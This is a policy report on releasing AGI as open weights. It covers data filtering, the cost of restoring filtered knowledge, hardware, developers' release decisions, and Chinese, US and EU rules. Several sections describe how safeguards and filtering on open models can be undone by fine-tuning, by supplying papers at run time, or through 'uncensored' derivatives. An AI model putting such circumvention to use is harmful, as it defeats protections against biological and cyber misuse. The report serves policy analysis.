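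Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, with the filtered model matching an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as many training tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method.

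Filtering also worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because an AGI would probably be far larger than any model in that study. But the largest of those models had 1.8 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 1,500 times as many, and nobody can be confident that the trend continues to that size.

#### What it costs to put the knowledge back

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a later study, was less encouraging about durability. Protein language models learn patterns in proteins much as ordinary language models learn patterns in text. The team, which included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good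 at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a chip common in AI data centres, and cost $47 to $79.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone with suitable data could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* with less than $100 of computing. They assume that the 17 hours of fine-tuning on two chips reported in that paper covered all four attacks. If each attack took 17 hours, the price would be about $170.

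Restoring a missing ability would cost more in a larger model, but perhaps still little compared with building the model. Pre-training the largest protein model took about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. Restoring the missing ability took 1.4 to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly 0.25 to 0.4 per cent of that. For a model that cost $500 million to pre-train, the same share would be between $1 million and $2 million. Most individuals could not afford that, but a government or a large company could. The share may change with model size, though the evidence conflicts. It rose with size in the protein study but fell in Rathi and Radford's experiments.

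The data may cost more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the data sets and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suspect that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore protects best when the missing knowledge is scarce, and offers little protection when that knowledge is in public databases, as viral protein sequences are.

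Partial cuts to training data seem to do little. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and roughly halved its use of several biology data sets. In OpenAI's comparison, gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way.

#### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

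A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone gives it to the model while it is running. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had the summary. The filtered models did well when they were given the summaries.

This happens because filtering removes facts but leaves general skills. A model that has never seen a paper can still read it, follow its argument and apply it to a new question. Many AI systems can also search the web, so the user may not have to find the paper. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

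O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little danger when a search engine can find the information, because a person could do the search without it. This is convincing for a model that only repeats what it finds, but less so for an AGI, which might combine hundreds of papers to work out a step that appears in none of them. A system that matches professionals in most fields would have to be good at learning unfamiliar subjects, and the better it is at that, the less filtering can achieve.

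Filtering can remove precise facts that appear in few documents, but it does not reliably remove tendencies such as producing abusive text. Hacking skills are probably also hard to filter out, because they draw on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, and removing them would harm a model's ability to program.

Newer methods use the material that a filter would discard. *DETER* (2026) uses it during pre-training to suppress the model's learning of the subject, which is meant to make the subject harder to teach later. Other researchers steer dangerous knowledge into a separate part of the network, which the developer can remove before publishing the model, while keeping the full version for trusted users. Tse and colleagues say this has worked only at small scale so far. With either method, someone could still give the published model the missing information while it runs.

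### Hardware as a restriction

The largest open-weight models are too big for a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at 4 bits each, or half a byte, they take up 1.4 terabytes. The H200, a chip widely used to run large models, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least ten of them:

1,400 ÷ 141 ≈ 9.9

Ten chips would leave only 10 gigabytes free for the working memory a model needs to process text. H200s usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic set-up is two servers, or 16 chips, which would leave about 850 gigabytes free. Storing each parameter at 16 bits, a common format in training, would require 40 chips for the weights alone.

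K3.1 Pro uses only part of its network for each token, which reduces computation but not storage, because different tokens may need different parts. Someone willing to wait longer for answers can keep most of the weights in cheaper, slower memory.

Renting the chips costs much less than buying them. Maiwald and colleagues assume an H200 rents for $5 an hour, though actual prices vary by provider and contract. At that rate, ten chips cost $50 an hour and 16 cost $80. Almost anyone with the skill to set the system up could afford an hour of use. Running 16 chips day and night for a month would cost about $58,000, which most individuals couldn't afford but a small company or a well-funded criminal group could.

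Most users don't need to rent chips. Hosting companies run open-weight models and charge per request, which spreads the hardware cost over many customers. A host can filter requests, keep records and ban users, which restores some of the control the developer gave up. But this control depends on every host choosing to use it, because a user whom one host turns away can try another. The user can also rent chips and run a private copy.

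Smaller derivatives lower the barrier further. Developers can distil a large model into a smaller one, and other people can then strip its safeguards. Wallace and colleagues point to an "uncensored" 8-billion-parameter model made this way from DeepSeek R1. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 4 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary laptop. Such a model is much weaker than the original. A laptop-sized derivative of the first AGI would probably not be an AGI, but it could still retain some of the original's most useful or most dangerous abilities.

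Hardware limits who can modify a model more than who can run it, because fine-tuning usually takes more memory. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. But a group that removes a model's safeguards can publish the modified version, and everyone else then needs only enough hardware to run it.

Some engineers want to encrypt the weights so that a chip could run or modify the model only with an authorised key. Tse and colleagues call the idea promising but say that nobody has demonstrated it at the scale of the leading models. If people need someone's permission to run a model, its developer has also not released it openly in the sense that matters here, even if anyone can download the encrypted file.

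### How close a restricted release comes to an unrestricted one

Whether a restriction holds depends on who is using the model. A large, law-abiding company would follow the licence, so restrictive terms could keep an AGI out of many commercial products. A casual user might accept the model's refusals, or might download a version without them. A skilled team could remove the refusals and restore some of the missing knowledge. A government could do the same at scale and ignore the licence. Legal restrictions would therefore reduce the benefits of a release more reliably than they would reduce deliberate misuse.

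A "restricted" open-weight release of a professional-level AGI would in practice be very close to an unrestricted one. The licence would still affect how businesses used the model, and gaps in the model's knowledge might delay attackers in a few fields where good data are scarce. A research-level AGI could help its users fill those gaps, so even they might not last. High hardware costs could at first keep most people from running either kind of system privately, but that barrier would fall as chips became cheaper and models more efficient.

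Publishing the weights therefore makes it almost certain that no important restriction will remain. The exception would be a system with a large and lasting gap in its abilities, if it still counted as an AGI.

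## Would a developer that had AGI release it?

Almost no restriction on an AGI would hold once its weights were public, so the last real control is the developer's decision whether to publish them. The first developer to build an AGI would probably keep it closed. A developer that caught up later would have more reason to publish, especially if rivals were already selling systems as good as its own. The best evidence for this is what companies have done as their models improved, because their statements about openness usually came with conditions and often changed.

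### OpenAI

When OpenAI launched as a non-profit in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their code and would share any patents with the world. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, recounts what followed. OpenAI released its first language model, GPT-1, with code and weights. It released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a smaller version, as it grew worried that people could use powerful models for harm such as influence campaigns. From GPT-3 onwards, it kept the weights of its main models private.

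The founders had expected this almost from the start. In January 2016, within a month of the launch, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk and the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, and he thought this did not require sharing the science. For the time being he favoured sharing everything, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 to defend itself against a lawsuit from Musk, so it had a reason to pick emails that helped its case, but these are consistent with what the company later did.

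OpenAI has since expressed regret about its openness policy twice, first for being too open and then for not being open enough. In a February 2023 statement quoted by Chatham House, the company said that its original thinking about openness had been wrong and that it now meant to share access to its systems safely. In early 2025, less than two weeks after DeepSeek published R1, chief executive Sam Altman answered a question about releasing weights by saying he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", according to Willison (2025). He added that some colleagues disagreed and that a new strategy was not the company's highest priority.

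Altman treated AGI separately in an essay that month, writing that OpenAI expected to give people more control over the technology, "including open-sourcing more". But SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) reports that he also expected AGI to require major decisions and safety limitations, some of them unpopular.

OpenAI has not published the weights of its best language model since GPT-2. It published gpt-oss in August 2025, but two days later it launched its stronger flagship, GPT-5, without weights. In August 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with near-leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports. Brockman has a commercial interest in saying this, because OpenAI competes with the companies that publish such models.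 Even so, his warning would make it awkward for OpenAI to publish the weights of a leading model.

### Meta

In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta wanted to build general intelligence and open-source it responsibly. That April, he told Dwarkesh Patel in a podcast interview that Meta would not publish a model if its abilities were qualitatively different and publishing it seemed irresponsible.

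Meta came to open release partly by accident. After its first LLaMA weights leaked in March 2023, it tried to have the copies taken down, but by July it was offering Llama 2 as an open download. Meta reported nearly 350 million downloads of Llama models by 2024.

Zuckerberg sounded more cautious in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In 2026 the company launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, explained that the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing" (Chavez 2026, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*). In Meta's internal review, the model's chemical and biological abilities had crossed the company's "high risk" threshold before mitigations.

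That reason makes sense technically, since Meta's safeguards would hold only on a service it ran itself. Keeping the model closed also helps Meta earn money from it, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. Meta later published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, so it has not given up open release. But it stopped publishing its flagship well before it had anything like the general intelligence that Zuckerberg talked of open-sourcing.

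### Chinese developers

Chinese companies made most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, so their choices matter most. The firmest commitment came from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company would not turn to closed models. He argued that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage when technology changes fast, and that its lasting strength is a team that keeps learning. DeepSeek has since published its main models, including R1 and V4 Pro. However, its models have always trailed the best closed models, so it has given up less by publishing than a leading developer would.

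Other Chinese companies grew more cautious in the second half of 2026.

| Flagship model | Launch | Weights | Precautions on hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Published 28 August | Tests with vetted partners before publication |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October | Published in early November | Hacking data removed from training |
| Tencent's Hy4 | 4 November | Promised for later | Training limited to defensive security |
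| Alibaba's Qwen4-Max | 16 November | Withheld, with smaller open models promised | Offensive hacking data filtered out |

#### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, and the model also became much better at exploiting them. On ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Z.ai measured a score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. The company wrote in the model's card that these skills had "developed faster than we expected". A developer may therefore promise to publish a model before it knows what the model will be able to do.

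Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model in controlled settings. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The German site KIberblick confirms that the weights appeared on 28 August.

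During the delay, Z.ai strengthened the model's safeguards against malicious requests, but anyone with the weights can remove those safeguards. The delay also gave defenders time to repair flaws, a more lasting benefit because the repairs still help whatever people do with the model. Z.ai listed 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and Ding and Anderson report in Bloomberg that it alerted organisations to weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights. But Z.ai announced the length of the delay at the start, which suggests that it always intended to publish. Axios notes that Z.ai also acknowledged it would have no control over the model afterwards.

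The danger may have been smaller than Brockman's warning implied. When the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench in July, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious result. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average across the 41 tasks. But GLM-5.3 is better at this than K3, since K3 scored only 32.2 in Z.ai's comparison.

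#### Reducing dangerous skills before publication

Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data and practice tasks but kept general programming. On the company's own test, the model found and exploited 81.0 per cent of the flaws, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the restrictions. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* notes that nobody has independently verified these results, and that K3.1 Pro still did better than the model before it. The restrictions therefore slowed the growth of hacking skills in Moonshot's open models but did not reverse it.

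Tencent took a similar approach with Hy4. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company trained the model to find and repair flaws but left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Tencent promised to publish the weights later with a report on its safety tests.

Moonshot also stated that it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit rises whenever a closed developer releases a model with better hacking skills, which lets Moonshot publish a more capable model than before. Applied to AGI, the same principle would stop Moonshot from being the first to release a dangerous ability but would let it follow a few months later. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it compared gpt-oss with models that people could already download.

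A fixed limit would be stricter. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones in the framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI. Developers may publish green-zone models in full, but should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone ones. They should suspend the release of any model that crosses a defined red line, for instance on biological weapons or hacking. A professional-level AGI without its safeguards could well cross one, and Z.ai would then have to keep it closed under its own framework. No outside body enforces the framework, and Z.ai has not yet had to decide whether to withhold such a model when releasing it would bring the company a great deal of attention.

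#### Alibaba's reversal

For years Alibaba published its smaller Qwen models and sold access to the larger "Max" models, according to 腾讯科技's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* (2026). On 13 August 2026 it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which The Decoder notes was the first Max model with public weights. Three months later Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights, though The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that smaller versions will follow.

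Safety alone does not explain the change well. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* reports that Alibaba had filtered offensive hacking material out of the training data, which is roughly the precaution Moonshot took before publishing. Alibaba may have judged the risk differently, wanted to protect its sales, or anticipated China's draft export rules, which could restrict "world-leading" models abroad. Alibaba has made AGI its primary goal, so its decision about Qwen4-Max is a better guide to what it would do with an AGI than its long record of publishing smaller models.

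### Why followers publish and leaders don't

A developer with the second-best model has little to gain from keeping it secret, because customers who want the best will pay someone else. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on Artificial Analysis's index at an average cost of $2.34 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60 at $0.68. Z.ai could not charge the premium that Anthropic's small lead allowed, so it had less to lose by giving its model away.

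A developer that trails the leaders can reach more users by publishing its model. A bank that would never send its records to a little-known foreign company can run that company's model on its own machines, and the developer cannot later cut it off or raise the price. Other developers then build tools and products around the model. Among the disclosed base models in government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, Chavez counts Llama in 14 of 36 cases and Qwen in 5, four of which date from 2025.

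The follower can also profit from complements, products that people buy together, such as printers and ink. When one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises. A free model increases demand for computing power, so Alibaba can rent out more cloud servers and Nvidia can sell more chips. Meta could use better models in its own apps. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because the company did not make its money by selling access to models.

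Free models also put pressure on rivals' prices. Björkegren cites two studies in which open-weight models cost 70 to 90 per cent less to use than closed models of similar ability. By releasing a free model, a company that cannot take the leader's customers may still reduce what the leader earns from them, which would leave the leader less to spend on its next model.

Suppose a follower earns $200 million a year from selling access. If publishing would lose it half of that but bring in $150 million from cloud sales and support, it would come out $50 million ahead. A leader that earns $20 billion and would also lose half would need $10 billion in new business to break even. These illustrative figures show why a company might publish one year and stop the next if it takes the lead.

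The licences of some recent Chinese models already limit who can offer them as a service. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence but wrote its own for GLM-5.3. ITHome reports that companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review before they offer GLM-5.3 as a service. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3.1 Pro are more commercial, and require a host with revenue above $20 million a year to sign an agreement with the company, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Without such a term, any cloud provider could sell the model in competition with Moonshot and pay nothing towards its training.

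These terms would barely limit the spread of an AGI, but they show that developers start to protect their revenue as their models approach the frontier.

### How AGI changes the calculation

Companies mostly sell today's models as tools. A professional-level AGI could do whole jobs, so its owner could sell finished accounting or legal work, or use the system to enter other businesses. Exclusive control would be worth some share of what firms now pay professionals, which is far more than they spend on software. The first developer to have such a system would give up most of that value by releasing it openly. It would also lose control over misuse, and courts, customers and governments might hold it responsible for the harm.

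Releasing an AGI would become more attractive once several companies sold comparable systems. Competition would push the price down towards the cost of running an AGI, so a developer that arrived at that point would have little exclusive income to lose. It might gain a good deal by selling complements such as computing power, which would be scarce if everyone could run an AGI. Alibaba, which plans to build 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, would be well placed to benefit. A developer with too few chips to serve its own customers would also lose less by letting others run the model.

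This argument is weaker for research-level AGI. A company that developed it second could still use it privately to build a better system and overtake the leader. Publishing would give the same opportunity to everyone behind it. So the usual reasons for a follower to publish might never apply, even if several such systems existed.

A developer also ignores much of the effect that publication has on other people. Most of the benefits would go to users, and most of the harm to victims of misuse. Ding and Anderson, citing researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, report that hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. DeepSeek did not pay for the damage, though its reputation may have suffered. A company could therefore publish an AGI when publication does more harm than good, or withhold one when publication would do more good than harm.

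### What bond markets suggest

If open and closed AI have different economic consequences, investors might react differently to news of each. Björkegren tested this with 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed. The study builds on work by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term interest rates on US government debt fell around the releases of AI models, most of which were closed.

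Both studies rest on the theory that people have less reason to save if they expect either great abundance or human extinction. Either belief should raise long-term interest rates, so a fall in rates could mean that investors think both outcomes less likely, or that they expect slower growth.

Björkegren looked at each trading day from 15 days before a release to 15 days after it. Many of these periods overlapped, so he estimated the effects of open and closed releases together:

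change in yield on a day = effect of nearby open releases + effect of nearby closed releases + general trend + noise

Here the yield is the interest rate that a bond pays at its current price. Adding up the daily effects gives the total movement around a typical release. For 30-year government bonds, the results were as follows, where 100 basis points make one percentage point:

| Type of release | Movement in yield after 15 days | p-value |
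|---|---|---|
| Closed | Down 13 to 18 basis points | 0.01 or below |
| Open | Up 11 to 15 basis points | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| Difference | 27 to 30 basis points | Below 0.01 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a movement at least this large if releases had no effect. With all releases pooled, the movements roughly cancelled out. Corporate bonds followed a similar pattern, and inflation-protected bonds followed a weaker one. None of model quality, distance from the frontier or changes in AGI forecasts consistently explained the difference. Among open models, whether the developer was Chinese made no meaningful difference.

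The gap between open and closed releases is the firmest result. The rise after open releases is less certain, because in some of Björkegren's checks he could not distinguish it from the ordinary trend. To conclude that the releases caused these effects, we must also assume that companies choose release dates independently of other news that moves bonds, which is hard to establish with 47 events. Even if the effect is real, it has several possible explanations. Investors may expect open models to lead many more firms to borrow and invest, or they may think open AI makes very good or very bad outcomes more likely.

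Share prices offer a more direct test of whether open releases hurt rivals. Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, which commentators attributed to DeepSeek's R1. But Björkegren found no consistent pattern across releases. In 2023 and 2024, shares in large American technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. Over the full period, Google and Amazon shares did slightly better around open releases. Open models may well reduce the prices rivals charge, but investors have not reliably treated their release as bad news for the largest companies.

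### Developers with other motives

Some developers do not need to make a profit. Chavez and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, counted 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China. Forty-three had published their weights or promised to, and only three were clearly closed. Governments want models that work in their own languages and do not depend on a foreign supplier, and publishing the weights helps local companies and universities use the models.

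But these governments gave up little, since few if any of their models rivalled the strongest commercial ones. At least 23 of the projects also built on someone else's open-weight model, so they depend on companies such as Meta and Alibaba continuing to publish. An AGI would be worth far more to a state, economically and militarily. A government that had one might lend it to allies but refuse to publish it. A country falling behind might see more advantage in a public release, which would deprive its rivals of their lead.

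Non-profit groups have the clearest record of full openness. More than 1,000 researchers worked on BLOOM, a language model comparable to GPT-3, and released it in 2022 with its code and details of its training data. But BLOOM came out two years after GPT-3, and leading models have since become much more expensive to build. A non-profit would probably need a government or a very rich donor to pay for an AGI, and either might set conditions on its release.

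A few companies have made open release part of their purpose. Reflection AI, an American start-up, raised $2 billion in October 2025 with a plan to publish the weights of frontier models. SingularityNET has pursued AGI on a decentralised network since 2017 but has not produced a model near the frontier. Mistral started as an open developer but withheld the weights of its first Mistral Large in early 2024. It has now published the weights of Mistral Large 4.

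OpenAI's history is a reason to doubt that a developer will keep to its founding purpose once it succeeds. A group could make a promise to release AGI harder to break by publishing the weights at intervals during training, so that it had little left to withhold at the end. But investors who expected to profit from an AGI would have good reason to object to this.

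## What do governments allow, and what could they prevent?

To publish an AGI, a developer also needs a government that allows it. As of early December 2026, no law in China, the United States or the European Union forbids publishing a model simply because it is very capable. A Chinese draft law would require a licence before publication, though the government promises to grant one automatically for open-source releases.

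| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Effect on an open release |
|---|---|---|
| China's export registration | In force since 16 October 2026 | Developers register before exporting listed technology |
| China's revised export catalogue | Draft | Licences for the largest and highest-ranked models, and bans on some hacking technology |
| US export rule on model weights | Withdrawn in May 2025 | Published weights were exempt |
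| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish safety documents |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Testing and risk reduction for the most capable models, open or closed |

### China's draft export rules

China keeps a catalogue of sensitive technologies. It bans exports of the prohibited ones and requires a licence to export the restricted ones. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI (商务部, 2026). Six of the AI technologies would be prohibited and 17 restricted, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

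The most important entry for an open AGI restricts the "core technology" of large models, which includes their weights, source code and architecture. As Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains, a developer would need a licence if its model met any one of three tests:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- The model ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

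Kimi K3 would need a licence because it has 2.8 trillion parameters, which meets the second test regardless of how much compute its training used. It almost certainly doesn't meet the first test, which is 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October was estimated to have reached that level, and that the largest training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with 104 billion active parameters, like K3.1 Pro, would reach 10²⁶ FLOP only after training on about 160 trillion tokens, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token.

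ChinaTalk considers parameter count a better measure than training computation for Chinese models, because many of them use only a small part of a very large network for each token. But developers choose the parameter count, so they could design a model just under the limit. Only four Chinese models have exceeded it since mid-2024. More will soon, because Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

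The ranking test is much vaguer. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industry platforms, in China and abroad, without naming any. A model could meet the test by ranking high in any one of overall performance, a specialised skill, the number of requests users send, safety or training efficiency. Vals AI ranked K3 second overall in July, while Agent Arena ranked the newer K3.1 Pro thirteenth in November, so the outcome could depend on which list an official consulted. A professional-level AGI would probably meet the test on any list, even if it were small.

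Reports differ on whether the size and ranking tests apply only to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg report, describes the tests as applying to models trained on such data, while Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat training on it as a separate reason to require a licence. The law firm lists exceptions to the data test, including one for models with no more than 0.1 per cent important data if the developer meets further conditions, but notes that they do not exempt a model from the other tests. The lawyers' reading is more detailed and seems safer to rely on. Under it, a model trained on no important data could still need a licence.

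#### How open releases would get through

The draft exempts technology that is already public, so people could keep sharing K3 freely. The exemption doesn't cover a first release, because the weights are not public until the developer posts them. For new releases, the ministry promises automatic licensing. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that exports of this kind could go ahead more or less as soon as the company files.

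Oddly, the draft would make private sales of weights harder while leaving open release and hosted services fairly easy. A developer would need an ordinary export licence, for example, to hand over a restricted model's weights to a foreign bank that wanted to run the model on its own servers. The developer would get a licence automatically if it published the same weights for the whole world, and would need no licence to sell access through an API or an app.

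Automatic licensing would still give the ministry advance notice of each release and a procedure it could make stricter. Jincheng Tongda & Neal also warn companies not to rely on the promise until the final rules appear. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish large models before then, because the controls will not cover models that are already public.

#### Bans on hacking technology

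For an AGI, the proposed bans could matter more than the licences. One would cover AI technology that generates malicious code, adapts to get past defences and changes the code to avoid detection. It would apply if the technology meets set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Technology that helps people find software flaws would need only a licence. An open-source developer could not use automatic licensing to get around a ban, because it applies only to restricted technologies, not prohibited ones.

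A professional-level AGI would have the skills of a good security engineer, and someone who removed its refusals could presumably use it to write such code. It is unclear whether that would make the whole model a prohibited technology, because officials might apply the ban only to purpose-built hacking tools, or they might apply it to any model that scores above the thresholds. Developers can lower the risk by weakening a model's offensive skills, and Ding and Anderson report that several have done so. But a system that is good at all other programming may be hard to keep below the thresholds.

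Another proposed ban covers models that are trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive legal category, and then offered as services. This could keep an AGI closed if the state had supplied its own records to help build it.

The ministry's reasons for the bans would apply at least as strongly to AGI. A spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* warned that non-state actors could use such technologies to threaten national security and "the shared security of humanity". ChinaTalk reads the entry on frontier models as mainly a way to protect Chinese intellectual property, and an AGI would be far more valuable than any current model. Beijing's promise to open-source developers is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat the first Chinese AGI.

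#### What already binds developers

The registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue replaces it. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or passes control of it to a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to the ministry's answers to reporters, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

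None of the listed cases mentions open-source release, but the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to it. Two leading developers have evidently taken the cautious view that registration is required. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a 22 October report by an account run by China's state broadcaster that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The requirement did not stop open publication, at least in its first week.

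The consultation closed on 15 November, and China seems not to have published a final catalogue by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, treats the final scope as undecided, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still calls the changes proposed.

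The 2023 revision took about a year, from a draft in late 2022 to the final version on 21 December 2023. In between, the ministry dropped more entries and narrowed several on frontier technologies after comments from industry, according to 段, 鲁 and colleagues (2024) in *因时而变*. The next revision took about six months, from a draft in January 2025 to the final version that July. The 2023 catalogue took effect on the day it was published, so developers may get little warning this time either.

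### The United States

American policy has moved from monitoring open models to encouraging them. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence on the risks, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to act.

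In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule covering advanced chips and model weights. The rule required a licence to export the weights of the strongest closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, the same threshold that China has now proposed. Published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one were exempt, so a strong open release would have loosened the rule for closed developers too. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most of it would have applied.

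The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the choice between open and closed release to developers. It also called on the federal government to create a supportive environment for open models, partly on the grounds that open American models could become global standards. In August 2026 the White House added a framework for testing advanced models.

Existing US export law generally does not control technology that its owner has made available to everyone, including by posting it online. Posting a model's weights therefore takes them out of the rules, whereas the Chinese draft would require the developer to get a licence first. But the Commerce Department can narrow this exemption. Since 2020 it has kept control of certain computer files for making guns, even when someone posts them publicly.

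The department has also used its powers against closed models. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心, a public body in Shenzhen, reports that in June 2026 the department barred foreign entities from using two AI models. In early July the same body reported that the department had withdrawn an export-control order on Anthropic's main models. The government can therefore restrict a leading model quickly and reverse its decision soon afterwards.

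California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. These duties also apply to open-weight releases, but the law doesn't let the state block a release. An American company could therefore release an AGI openly today if it met these requirements and the federal government did not intervene.

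### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the clearest rules on how openness affects a developer's duties. Providers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They must still meet the copyright and training-data duties, because the weights reveal little about what data the model was trained on or whether the provider respected copyright.

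The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning that their most advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU market. The Act presumes such risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Unless the provider successfully rebuts the presumption, it must test the model (including by deliberately attacking it), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

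Open models lose the exemption at this point because publishing a dangerous capability does not make it less dangerous. The Act's preamble also warns that compliance may be harder to ensure after an open release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold or learning that it will, so regulators can learn of a model while it is still being trained.

The European threshold is ten times lower than the one in the Chinese draft. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained with 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the European threshold. A model with as many active parameters as K3.1 Pro would cross it after training on about 16 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a modern training run. K3.1 Pro might not qualify for the exemption anyway, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for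 some uses, and Moonshot requires one from larger hosting companies.

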